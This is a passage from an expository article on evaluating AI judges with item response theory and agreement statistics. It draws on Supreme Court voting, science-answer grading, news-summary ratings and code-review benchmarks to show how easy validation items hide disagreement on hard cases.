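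Thomas and Sotomayor agreed in 26 of 58 cases, but 19 of those were unanimous. They agreed in only 7 of the other 39. Thomas and Alito agreed in most of those 39, so removing the unanimous cases hardly changes their agreement rate. The gap between the two pairs' agreement rates therefore grows from 43 percentage points to 64.

A typical validation sample for an AI judge would hide much more of the disagreement on hard cases. Suppose 90% of the Court's cases were unanimous and the justices voted as before in the rest. Thomas and Sotomayor would then agree 92% of the time, and Thomas and Alito 98%. Many evaluators would accept an AI judge that agreed with their reference labels 92% of the time, but in this example it would match those labels in less than one in five of the cases that divide the Court.

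### How far the comparison holds

The justices choose their cases. In the 2024 term they agreed to hear 68 of the 4,021 petitions they considered, or 1.7%. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) warns that the cases they hear do not fully represent the Court's decisions, most of which turn appeals away. Counts of full opinions also leave out most emergency rulings. *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026) counts 140 full-Court rulings on emergency applications in the 2024 term, more than twice the number of full opinions.

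The Court declines to hear most easy cases, whereas AI validation samples are mostly easy, so a unanimous decision may settle a difficult question. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in remarks reported by KRDO, noting that nine people appointed by five presidents unanimously resolve about 40% of their cases, on questions that had divided lower courts. That is decent evidence that the justices are competent and that the law constrains them, but it isn't evidence about how they would vote when the law leaves room for disagreement.

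Unanimous votes can also almost rule out some kinds of judge. A judge who tossed a coin would have about one chance in 520,000 of matching the other eight justices on all 19 unanimous cases. An incompetent judge, or one who sold every vote to the highest bidder, would be unlikely to do much better. If those cases all had dividing points at −6, the 19 votes would change the odds between our liberal and our conservative by only 2%. They also would not expose a judge who took bribes only in close cases.

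Placing the justices on a single line may also be too simple. Martin and Quinn cite their earlier work, in which about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985 fitted one dimension, but other researchers, studying earlier years, had found two or three. Recent votes also give reason to doubt that one dimension is enough. *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) places Brett Kavanaugh at 0.56 and Gorsuch at 1.10, close together compared with Sonia Sotomayor at −4.19. Yet Kavanaugh agreed with each of them in only 45% of the divided cases.

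The eight 5–4 decisions that the Harvard Law Review lists for that term show the same problem. If one line explained everything, each decision would split the justices at a single point on that line. None fits this pattern exactly, though two would if we treated Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh as tied, which is reasonable because their scores are so close. In three of the other six, Gorsuch joined Roberts and the three liberal justices while Barrett and Kavanaugh, who are nearer the liberals on the line than he is, dissented. The model allows for random noise, and eight close cases are a small sample, but a second dimension is a plausible explanation. An AI judge might likewise share people's views on free speech but not on privacy, so contested cases about one would be a poor guide to its position on the other.

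### Too strict or too lenient

The standard voting model also assumes that the chance of a yes vote either only rises or only falls along the line. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) blame this assumption for some strange results in Congress, where the usual methods place left-wing representatives such as Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib on the conservative side of the Democratic caucus. A representative who thinks a bill does too little may vote against it, as may one who thinks it does too much. Support for such a bill should be highest in the middle and fall toward both ends.

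Something similar happens when a case has a right answer but the trait being measured is a tendency, such as strictness, rather than an ability. More ability should never make a judge worse, but either more or less strictness can. An overly strict judge of chatbot replies might reject harmless medical advice, and an overly lenient one might approve dangerous advice.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a curve for these tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and a model is likely to pass if its propensity θ falls inside. Writing σ for the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the chance of passing is

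P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first curve lowers the chance when there is too little of the tendency, and the second lowers it when there is too much. The constant A makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance is close to one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, no amount of the tendency is too much, and the formula becomes the ordinary ability model.

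They illustrate the width of the band with a model that prefers red objects to blue ones and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly. In these terms, an easy case has a wide band, and many different judges can get it right.

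Suppose a well-balanced judge has a strictness of 0 and an overly strict judge has a strictness of 1.5. On an easy case with a band from −4 to 4 (and a = 1 before the adjustment for width), the balanced judge is certain to be right and the strict judge is right 97% of the time. If the band runs only from −1 to 1, the strict judge's chance of being right falls to 23%. One correct verdict on the narrow case is therefore about as much evidence that the judge is balanced as 50 correct verdicts on the easy case.

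An overly lenient judge at −1.5 would have the same chance of being right on each case as the strict one. Because the bands are centered on zero, an evaluator could not tell the two apart from any number of right-or-wrong results on items like these. The evaluator would need items with off-center bands, or a record of whether each error was too strict or too lenient.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve language models on four propensities: preferring red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions on unfamiliar topics. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, kept them easy so that ability would not limit the results, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the ideal bands. They instructed each model to lean one way or the other, to seven different degrees. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 for most combinations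 of model and propensity, but one model barely responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

Unlike a Supreme Court justice, an AI judge can become stricter or more lenient because of a single sentence of instructions. An evaluator who measures its agreement under one prompt may therefore not learn much about its strictness under another.

Measuring propensities also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, adding propensities to 18 measures of what each question demanded raised the average score by at most 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on, and close to zero otherwise. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity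 Measurement (2026)*, proposes a general set of propensities so that researchers don't have to invent new scales for each problem.

For contested cases, the hard part is deciding where the ideal band lies. People may disagree about how strict a verdict a reply deserves, so a judge can pass by one person's standard and fail by another's. The Court model avoids this problem because it has no right answers, but that also means it can only show where a judge's position lies. Whoever appoints the judge still has to decide which positions are acceptable.

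## Exam answers and news summaries: people and models find different items hard

Unlike Supreme Court cases, science exams usually have an answer key, so grading them is a good way to see how a judge's accuracy changes as items get harder. Cong and colleagues' study of short science answers treats AI judges as test-takers. It uses two public collections: SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics. Each item contains a question, a reference answer and a student's response. Experts had labeled every response as correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject.

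The 17 judges were freely downloadable language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were not very good at the task. On SciEntsBank, the average judge matched the experts' label 40% of the time and the best judge 55%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### Which answers are difficult to grade

Cong and colleagues extend the Rasch model with a term, u, for each judge's particular strength or weakness on a question:

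P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + u))).

They fitted θ, b and u to all the hits and misses, with a penalty on extreme values. They assumed that discrimination was equal across responses, because estimating it would have added a parameter for each one.

Each difficulty estimate rests on only 17 right-or-wrong results. As a check, the judges were repeatedly split into two random halves, and difficulty was estimated separately from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79 on both collections, so some responses really are more difficult than others for models of this kind.

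They then sorted the responses into five equal groups by difficulty, and accuracy fell with each harder group. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, the five judges they discuss in detail scored between 2% and 17%, worse than random guessing. Part of this drop comes from the sorting itself, because a response ends up in the hardest fifth when these same judges get it wrong. If all responses were equally difficult and every judge had a 40% chance of grading each one correctly, luck alone would produce an "easiest" fifth with 57% accuracy and a "hardest" fifth with 24%. The real judges did worse than 24%, apparently because they made the same mistakes as one another. As difficulty rose, they more often labeled partially correct responses as correct and all other kinds as partially correct.

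Judges with similar overall scores could differ a lot on the hardest responses. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 50.8% of SciEntsBank and OpenChat-3.5 on 44.6%, but on the hardest fifth OpenChat scored 15.9% and Qwen 4.1%. An evaluator who chose between them by overall accuracy would have picked the worse judge for the hard cases. In a Rasch model, where only ability and difficulty matter, the abler judge has the better chance on every item, so this reversal could only be luck. The term for particular questions may explain some of the reversal, in which case a single ability score is not enough to choose a judge for hard cases.

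Ability didn't carry over perfectly between subjects either. OpenChat ranked eighth of 17 on SciEntsBank and first on Beetle, although both use the same task and the same five labels. The steepness with which a judge's accuracy fell as difficulty rose was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two collections. Some of that consistency may reflect overall ability, since the accuracy of a judge that does badly everywhere can't fall much.

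Responses were harder to grade when their meaning was further from the reference answer (correlations of about −0.3 on SciEntsBank and −0.26 on Beetle) and when they were unlike other students' responses (about 0.2 on both). Length hardly mattered. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that an unusual response is hard for a judge to grade even when a teacher would have no trouble with it.

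Two other studies support this. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had AI judges score answers to riddles. Individual judges rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labeled simply correct. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants graded students' proofs alongside a language model. On one part of a problem, the two groups of people agreed on the quality of 93% of the solutions, so an evaluator looking for easy validation items would have included it, but each group agreed with the model on only 33%. The model often marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

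### Separating strict raters from bad summaries

Cong and colleagues' study of science answers has no data on which responses people find difficult. Comparing what people and models find difficult requires both to rate the same items, and a way to separate an item's difficulty from the rater's strictness. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using SummEval, the collection of 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan also used. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 open-weight judges, again with at most 14 billion parameters, score the summaries in the same way.

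They used the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989). It compares the chances of two neighboring scores, c and c + 1:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, not the ability of a judge. ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the severity of the dimension (high scores may be rarer for coherence than for fluency), and τ_c is the threshold between the two scores. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, a rater one unit stricter will choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time. People and models can differ systematically in severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measured how severely language models rate hate speech and found that all of them were less severe than the median person.

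Once fitted, the model predicts an expected score for each rater on each item, where an item is one summary rated on one dimension. The difference between the actual and expected scores is the residual, e. Cong and colleagues define an item's residual hardness, H, as the average size of the residuals over a panel of n raters:

H = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_n|) / n.

If the expected score is 4 for all eight raters and they all give a 4, H is 0. If half instead give a 5 and half give a 3, H is 1. A low-quality summary is not necessarily hard, because the model already predicts low scores for it.

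### Agreement on quality without agreement on hardness

Cong and colleagues fitted the model to the people and the AI judges separately. The two panels' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness, over 6,400 items, had a rank correlation of only 0.09. The researchers called an item hard for a panel if its hardness was above that panel's median.

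| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Of the items that were easy for people, 47% were hard for the AI judges. The figure would have been 50% if difficulty for people and difficulty for the judges were unrelated. For consistency, which requires checking the summary's claims against the article, the figure was 73%.

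Such items are also hard to spot in advance. Cong and colleagues trained a classifier to find them from the wording and length of the article and summary, along with features such as the number of digits and negations. Given one item that was easy for people but hard for the judges and one that was not, the classifier ranked the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The low correlation for quality is partly due to disagreement between the two groups of human raters. Narayanan found that the average scores of SummEval's experts and crowdworkers barely correlate with each other (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the dimension). Pooling their scores produces a measure of quality that reflects neither group's judgment, and an item can look hard just because the groups disagree about it. Cong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the three experts and the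 seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

### How much of the gap is noise

Noise pulls any correlation toward zero. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that is not noise. If two measurements have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, their observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂). In the full panels, the quality estimates had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95, so noise lowered their correlation by only about a tenth. Cong and colleagues give no reliability for residual hardness, but it is probably much lower, because each value is an average over a few raters, just three in the expert panel.

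By a rough calculation, noise could account for a good part of the gap. If raters' errors are independent and normally distributed, and their typical size varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, hardness would have a reliability of about 0.30 with three raters and 0.50 with seven. The observed correlation of 0.09 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.24. If the typical size of errors varied by only 20%, the true correlation would be about 0.40. For noise to reduce a true correlation as high as 0.69 to 0.09, the two reliabilities would have to average about 0.13.

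In the appendices, Cong and colleagues test other explanations by removing raters who fitted the statistical model badly, letting each rater be stricter on some dimensions than on others, and fitting one model to people and AI judges together. The rank correlation for hardness stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. None of these checks adds more ratings per item, so they don't show how much of the low correlation is due to noise.

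A more serious problem is that an item can have high residual hardness even when raters agree on it. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four dimensions. Suppose every rater gives a well-written but inaccurate summary a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency. The model predicts scores in between, so both items count as hard even though nobody hesitated or disagreed. Cong and colleagues found that the correlation between hardness and a weighted measure of agreement among raters was about −0.85 on every dimension for people, but ranged from −0.37 to −0.62 for the AI judges. Hardness therefore mostly reflects disagreement in the human panel, but much of it could reflect something else in the AI panel.

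This matters most for consistency, which looks like the AI judges' weak point, although the 74.7% is not an error rate. Choi and colleagues also tested seven larger judges on SummEval, and all seven correlated better with the human scores on consistency (0.55 to 0.75) than on any other dimension. Perhaps only small models struggle to check facts. Or perhaps the small models were also fairly good at it, and their consistency scores fitted the statistical model badly because those scores had little to do with the summary's other qualities.

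The items that stronger judges find hard may overlap more with those that people find hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and classified the same texts themselves. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three researchers agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they didn't.

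Much of this shared difficulty seems to come from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. Vague instructions cause trouble for both people and models, so choosing items on which people agree probably removes many that would divide the models. But it would not remove the proof that two groups of teaching assistants found easy and the model graded differently.

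### Stable judges

An evaluator without labels for hard cases might at least check whether the judge gives stable verdicts, as Choi and colleagues do in the first phase of their method. They describe each version of the judge's prompt, the original and three altered ones, with a graded response model:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here θ is again the quality of the text, α is the discrimination of that version of the prompt, and β_k is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least k. The chance of scoring exactly k is the chance of scoring at least k minus the chance of scoring at least k + 1. All four versions share one θ for a given text, but each has its own α and thresholds β_k.

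A judge has to pass two tests in this phase. For the first, Choi and colleagues take the texts that received the same score under one version of the prompt, measure how much their estimated quality varies, and average this over the scores. The coefficient of variation, C_V, is the standard deviation of that average across the four versions divided by its mean, and it should be under 0.1. But C_V would also be low if all four versions were equally noisy. The second test is therefore the reliability of the quality estimates,

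ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + E[σ²]),

where θ̂ is a text's estimated quality and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. It should be over 0.7. Both cutoffs are conventions borrowed from other fields, and neither comes from evidence about AI judges.

Choi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models on summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images. None of the seven was reliable in every setting. On SummEval, 9 of the 28 combinations of model and dimension passed both tests. On images, none passed because C_V was always at least 0.16, even though ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96. More detailed instructions generally made verdicts on dialogue less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

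The second phase compares judges with people and is meant only for judges that pass the first. One measure divides the judge's gap in estimated quality between the texts with the highest and lowest scores by the same gap for people. This ratio was above 1 in almost every case. The other measure is the Wasserstein distance between the judge's and people's distributions of quality estimates, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. This distance ignores which text got which estimate, so a judge could match the human distribution perfectly while ranking the texts in the opposite order. The distances for images were not clearly larger than those for text, yet the judges' scores for images had almost no correlation with people's.

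A model's result in the first phase did not always match its agreement with people. GPT-4o passed easily when rating the verbosity of chatbot answers (C_V of 0.04, ρ of 0.83), but its scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with people's. Gemini failed when rating the consistency of summaries because its ρ was 0.55, but its scores there had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, the highest in the study. Its ρ may have been low because it gave most summaries similar scores, which would leave little variation to measure.

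Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a judge is valid only if its verdict stays the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and changes when a small edit does. Rewording the prompt tests something like the first condition but not the second, so a judge that gave every essay a 3 would pass.

Stability on easy items is also a poor guide to stability on hard ones. Norman and colleagues measured how often judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Seven of 16 judges did so at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench, a harder set of items, as on MT-Bench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, at about 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates. Instability on hard items is a useful warning because, if an item has a right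 answer, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. Stability is weaker evidence, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Adding a second judge only partly helps. In *CulturalRiddles*, disagreement between the judges flagged answers that people also found difficult to score, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

### Easy for whom

Evaluators usually use human responses to decide which items are easy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, for example, sorts items by human consensus. But other researchers have found only a weak correlation between how difficult exam questions are for people and for models, so an item labeled easy can be hard for the AI judge, or the reverse.

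In the worked example of the code-reviewing judge, suppose that people find all 200 validation items easy, but 20 of them are difficult for AI judges (b = 2 instead of −3). A strong judge will miss about five of those 20. For an evaluator who knows which 20 are difficult, the expected evidence favors the judge being strong by nearly 60 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 if all 200 were easy for AI judges. An evaluator who assumes that all 200 are easy will treat the five misses as signs of incompetence and will typically conclude, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, that the strong judge is weak.

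The opposite mistake is to assume that items people find difficult are also difficult for an AI judge, which makes the judge look too good. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on ten items that people find difficult but AI judges find easy. An evaluator who makes this mistake would conclude that the ten agreements favor a strong judge by 19 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.2 to 1.

Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by estimating difficulty from the errors of several AI judges, as Cong and colleagues did with the science answers. This requires reliable labels for difficult items as well as easy ones, and judges similar to the one under test, because small models' errors may not show which items are difficult for a much stronger model.

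## Code summaries and commit messages: agreement by level of human consensus

Evaluators often have human ratings for hard items but no reliable right answers. They can still group the items by how much the raters agreed and measure the judge's agreement in each group. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with several datasets. In one, five people labeled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Across all pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the majority label about as well as the people agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 against 0.70). On the 58% of pairs where all five people chose the same label, alpha was 0.83 for Claude and 1.00 for the people. On the 16% where at most three agreed, it was 0.37 for Claude and 0.04 for the people. Claude looked as good as the people overall because it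 did worse on clear cases and seemed to do better on disputed ones.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, by He, Shan and colleagues, reanalyzes ratings from three software-engineering benchmarks to test whether AI judges really are better than people on disputed items. It finds two flaws in the usual comparison, either of which can make a judge look better than people when it isn't.

### Sorting items by consensus

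*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest of the three benchmarks, with 1,163 short summaries of what a piece of Java or Python code does. Three of nine raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. Crupi and colleagues rejected an older collection partly because its raters barely agreed, with an alpha of about 0.2 for content adequacy. They tried to keep disagreement low in their own benchmark by giving raters clear guidelines, and alpha reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

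The second benchmark consists of commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in a program. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had six experienced programmers score each message from 0 to 4 on how well it describes what changed ("What") and how well it explains the reason ("Why"). He and colleagues used the 400 human-written messages. In the third benchmark, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 Java code snippets. For each benchmark, He and colleagues used the best judge from the original study, or the best one available through an API: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

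They sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. A summary had high consensus if all three raters gave the same score, partial if two did, and low if all three differed. A commit message had high consensus if its six scores were identical, partial if they were within one point of each other, and low if any two were at least two points apart. Nine students almost never agree completely, so a snippet counted as high consensus if at least five scores equaled the median.

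| Benchmark and criterion | High | Partial | Low | Human alpha, all items | Human alpha, low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Java), content adequacy | 51% | 45% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Summaries (Python), content adequacy | 32% | 56% | 12% | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Commit messages, What | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Commit messages, Why | 21% | 29% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Code readability | 48% | 45% | 7% | 0.23 | −0.02 |

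The overall alpha for Why is 0.69, but alpha is 0.83 or higher on half of the messages and 0.40 on the other half. A judge's single agreement score for the benchmark also combines the two halves.

However, the group sizes depend on the sorting rules. A summary with scores of 5, 5 and 1 counts as partial consensus, while a commit message with five scores of 4 and one of 2 counts as low consensus. The table therefore exaggerates how much more people disagree about commit messages than about summaries.

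### Scoring a person the way we score the judge

GPT-4-turbo seems to do much better than people on the low-consensus summaries. For content adequacy, the reference label is the median of the human scores. GPT-4-turbo's alpha with that label is 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the raters' alpha with one another is about 0. On commit messages with low consensus about "Why", GPT-4 reaches 0.63 and the programmers 0.40.

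*Judge's Verdict* suggests that when a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, it may be filtering out individuals' mistakes, or it may be oversimplifying and ignoring reasonable minority views. Both interpretations assume that the higher agreement is real.

But the two figures measure different things. The human figure compares individual scores with each other, and both scores contain errors. The other figure compares the judge's scores with a median, in which many of the individual errors cancel out, so agreement is easier for the judge to reach.

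Zeng and colleagues concluded from a mismatch of this kind that GPT-4 could evaluate commit messages as well as people. On What, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the six programmers, and pairs of programmers had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. Suppose that the programmers' errors are independent and that any two of them correlate at r. Another programmer of the same quality would then correlate with the average of k programmers at

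r√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

With r = 0.67 and k = 6, this is 0.79. By this rough calculation, GPT-4's 0.65 was well below human level.

He and colleagues measure the human level directly with a held-out-human baseline. They compare each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores, then calculate a single alpha from all the comparisons. For What, the held-out programmers reach 0.65 and GPT-4 only 0.41. On messages with low consensus about Why, the human figure rises from 0.40 to 0.57. GPT-4 is still 0.06 ahead, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

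Whether the judge or a held-out person agrees more with the remaining people varies by study. Narayanan found that one expert's ratings of news summaries had an average correlation of 0.76 with the rest of the expert panel, compared with 0.55 for the largest judge. The experts had seen each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which probably raised their correlation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge picking the more persuasive of two arguments matched the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. In a fairer test that removed one person at a time, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did in 84% of comparisons.

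### How sorting by disagreement favors the judge

GPT-4-turbo was also still 0.43 ahead of the held-out humans on the low-consensus code summaries in both languages. One reason is that removing one of three raters leaves only two, too few for their errors to cancel out. The other is that these summaries are in the low-consensus group because the same three raters disagreed about them.

Suppose, for example, that three people and an AI judge each mark summaries as adequate or inadequate. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An evaluator sorts the summaries by whether the three people agree, then calculates for each group how often two people agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with a person.

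| Summaries | Share of all summaries | Two people agree | The judge agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| People unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% |
| People split | 48% | 33% | 56% |

The judge is exactly as good as each person, but it looks worse when they are unanimous and better when they are split. This happens because the evaluator sorted the summaries by the people's verdicts and not the judge's. On a split summary, one person disagrees with the other two, so only one of the three pairs of people agrees. Comparing the judge with the majority verdict, as most studies do, widens its lead on split summaries to 68% against 33%. Even a judge that tossed a coin would agree with each person half the time and appear to beat them on these summaries. Elangovan and colleagues made a similar point with a simulated random labeler.

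In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this kind of error circular analysis, because researchers use the same data to form groups and to test for differences between them. In their example, researchers group neurons by their activity before an experiment. The least active neurons then seem to become more active and the most active ones less active, which could happen even if the measurements were pure noise. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using separate data for grouping and testing.

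Because each summary had only three ratings, He and colleagues scored one of them as if it came from an AI judge and treated the summary as contested if the other two differed. This human "judge" beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries against the same two ratings, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30, so it probably did somewhat worse on contested summaries than a person would have.

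Each commit message had six ratings, which allowed a cleaner test. He and colleagues used three programmers' ratings to sort the messages and the other three's to test GPT-4, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. On messages with low consensus about Why, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. In another check, they removed one programmer and used the other five's ratings both to sort the messages and to supply the reference label. The removed programmer led GPT-4 by 0.04, again a difference that could be due to chance.

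GPT-4 therefore seems to be about as good as one programmer at judging Why on low-consensus messages. Matching one programmer is a low standard when programmers often disagree, so it is a weak reason to trust a single verdict from either GPT-4 or a programmer. GPT-4 is worse than the held-out programmers at judging What, even on low-consensus messages, where it trails them by 0.15 to 0.34.

### Falling short where people agree

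The judges also fall short of human agreement on unanimous items. On the high-consensus summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha for content adequacy was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, against 1.00 for people. The same selection effect exaggerates this gap. The raters' alpha is 1.00 only because the group excludes every summary they disagreed about. In the example above, a judge as good as any person matched the unanimous verdict only 79% of the time.

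In He and colleagues' check with the removed programmer, that programmer reached an alpha of 0.93 on What and 0.76 on Why when the other five were unanimous. GPT-4 was still significantly below both, so the sorting doesn't fully explain its shortfall. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus snippets fell from 0.27 to 0.13 in the same check, and what remained could be due to chance.

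Alpha can also be misleading on unanimous items. On Why, GPT-4's alpha was 0.58 for unanimous messages and 0.63 for low-consensus ones, which makes it look better when people disagreed. Three newer models scored between −0.03 and 0.30 on the unanimous messages. He and colleagues attribute such low values to skewed scores, which can push alpha toward zero, as they do kappa.

The same thing happened in Elangovan and colleagues' study. On 26 comparisons of chatbot answers where the human voters were unanimous, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with them 92% of the time, but its alpha was −0.02. An evaluator who compares a judge's alpha between consensus groups should also check the raw agreement and how the scores are distributed.

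The judges may also have fallen short partly because the raters had discussed how to score. Zeng and colleagues' six programmers first scored 50 messages each, then met to explain their differences and agree on how to use the scale. GPT-4 had only written definitions and a few examples. When Nakamura and colleagues classified political texts, they avoided such meetings so that people and models would have the same instructions. Recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though the tasks were also simpler, needing only a yes or no for each text. A judge may therefore misjudge an "easy" case because it wasn't told about a convention that all the raters share.

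### Newer models with the same prompts

He and colleagues also gave the original studies' prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table shows each judge's alpha with the reference label over all items for five of the nine comparisons.

| Benchmark and criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Java), content adequacy | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
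| Summaries (Python), content adequacy | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

None of the newer models beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. All three did better than it on What and worse on Why. For the conciseness of Java summaries, which the table leaves out, GPT-5.5's alpha was −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo.

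The newer models are unlikely to be worse at understanding code. The comparison somewhat favors the original judges, because Zeng and colleagues chose GPT-4 and its prompt from 32 combinations after testing them on the same 400 messages. The newer models may also apply a different standard from the raters, for example about how short a summary should be. In that case, their low scores reflect this difference more than their ability, and a more capable model won't necessarily agree more with people.

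Two systems that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini did no better overall, except on readability. There, CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 and SE-Jury reached 0.46, against 0.40 for a held-out student. CodeVisionary scored significantly higher than the held-out student when He and colleagues compared both with the same eight other students. This comparison covers all the snippets, so sorting by disagreement can't explain the result. It is the study's best evidence that a judge can match a panel better than one of the panel's own members does, although it comes from the benchmark where people agreed least.

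### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Results for three consensus groups make it hard to rank many judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, C is the average distance between two people's scores, and D is the average distance between the judge's score and a person's. R is the distance from a person's score that we would expect of a random scorer, one that ignores the item and draws from all the human scores in the benchmark. Each item has the weight

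w = max(0, R − C),

and the judge's score is

HCA = Σw(R − D) / Σw(R − C).

A random scorer gets about 0, and a judge as close to people as they are to one another gets 1.

He and colleagues illustrate this with three items scored on a five-point scale, assuming that the five scores are equally common in the benchmark. Three people give the first item 5, 5 and 5, the second 4, 4 and 3, and the third 1, 3 and 5, so the items have weights of 2, 0.67 and 0. The third item has no weight because the people's scores are further from one another than a random scorer's would be from them. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60, whatever it gives the third. Lowering its score for the first item by one point would reduce its HCA by 0.45.

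This makes sense if the aim is to measure agreement, because a reference label that people dispute is a poor target. But the score depends mostly on the cases people find clear. Messages with low consensus about Why make up half of the benchmark but receive only 17% of the weight. For content adequacy, low-consensus summaries receive almost no weight. Two judges could have the same HCA even if one gave sensible scores to the contested summaries and the other gave arbitrary ones.

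HCA's weights also differ from item information in item response theory. HCA gives the most weight to items on which people agree, even if every competent judge would get them right and they do little to show which judge is better.

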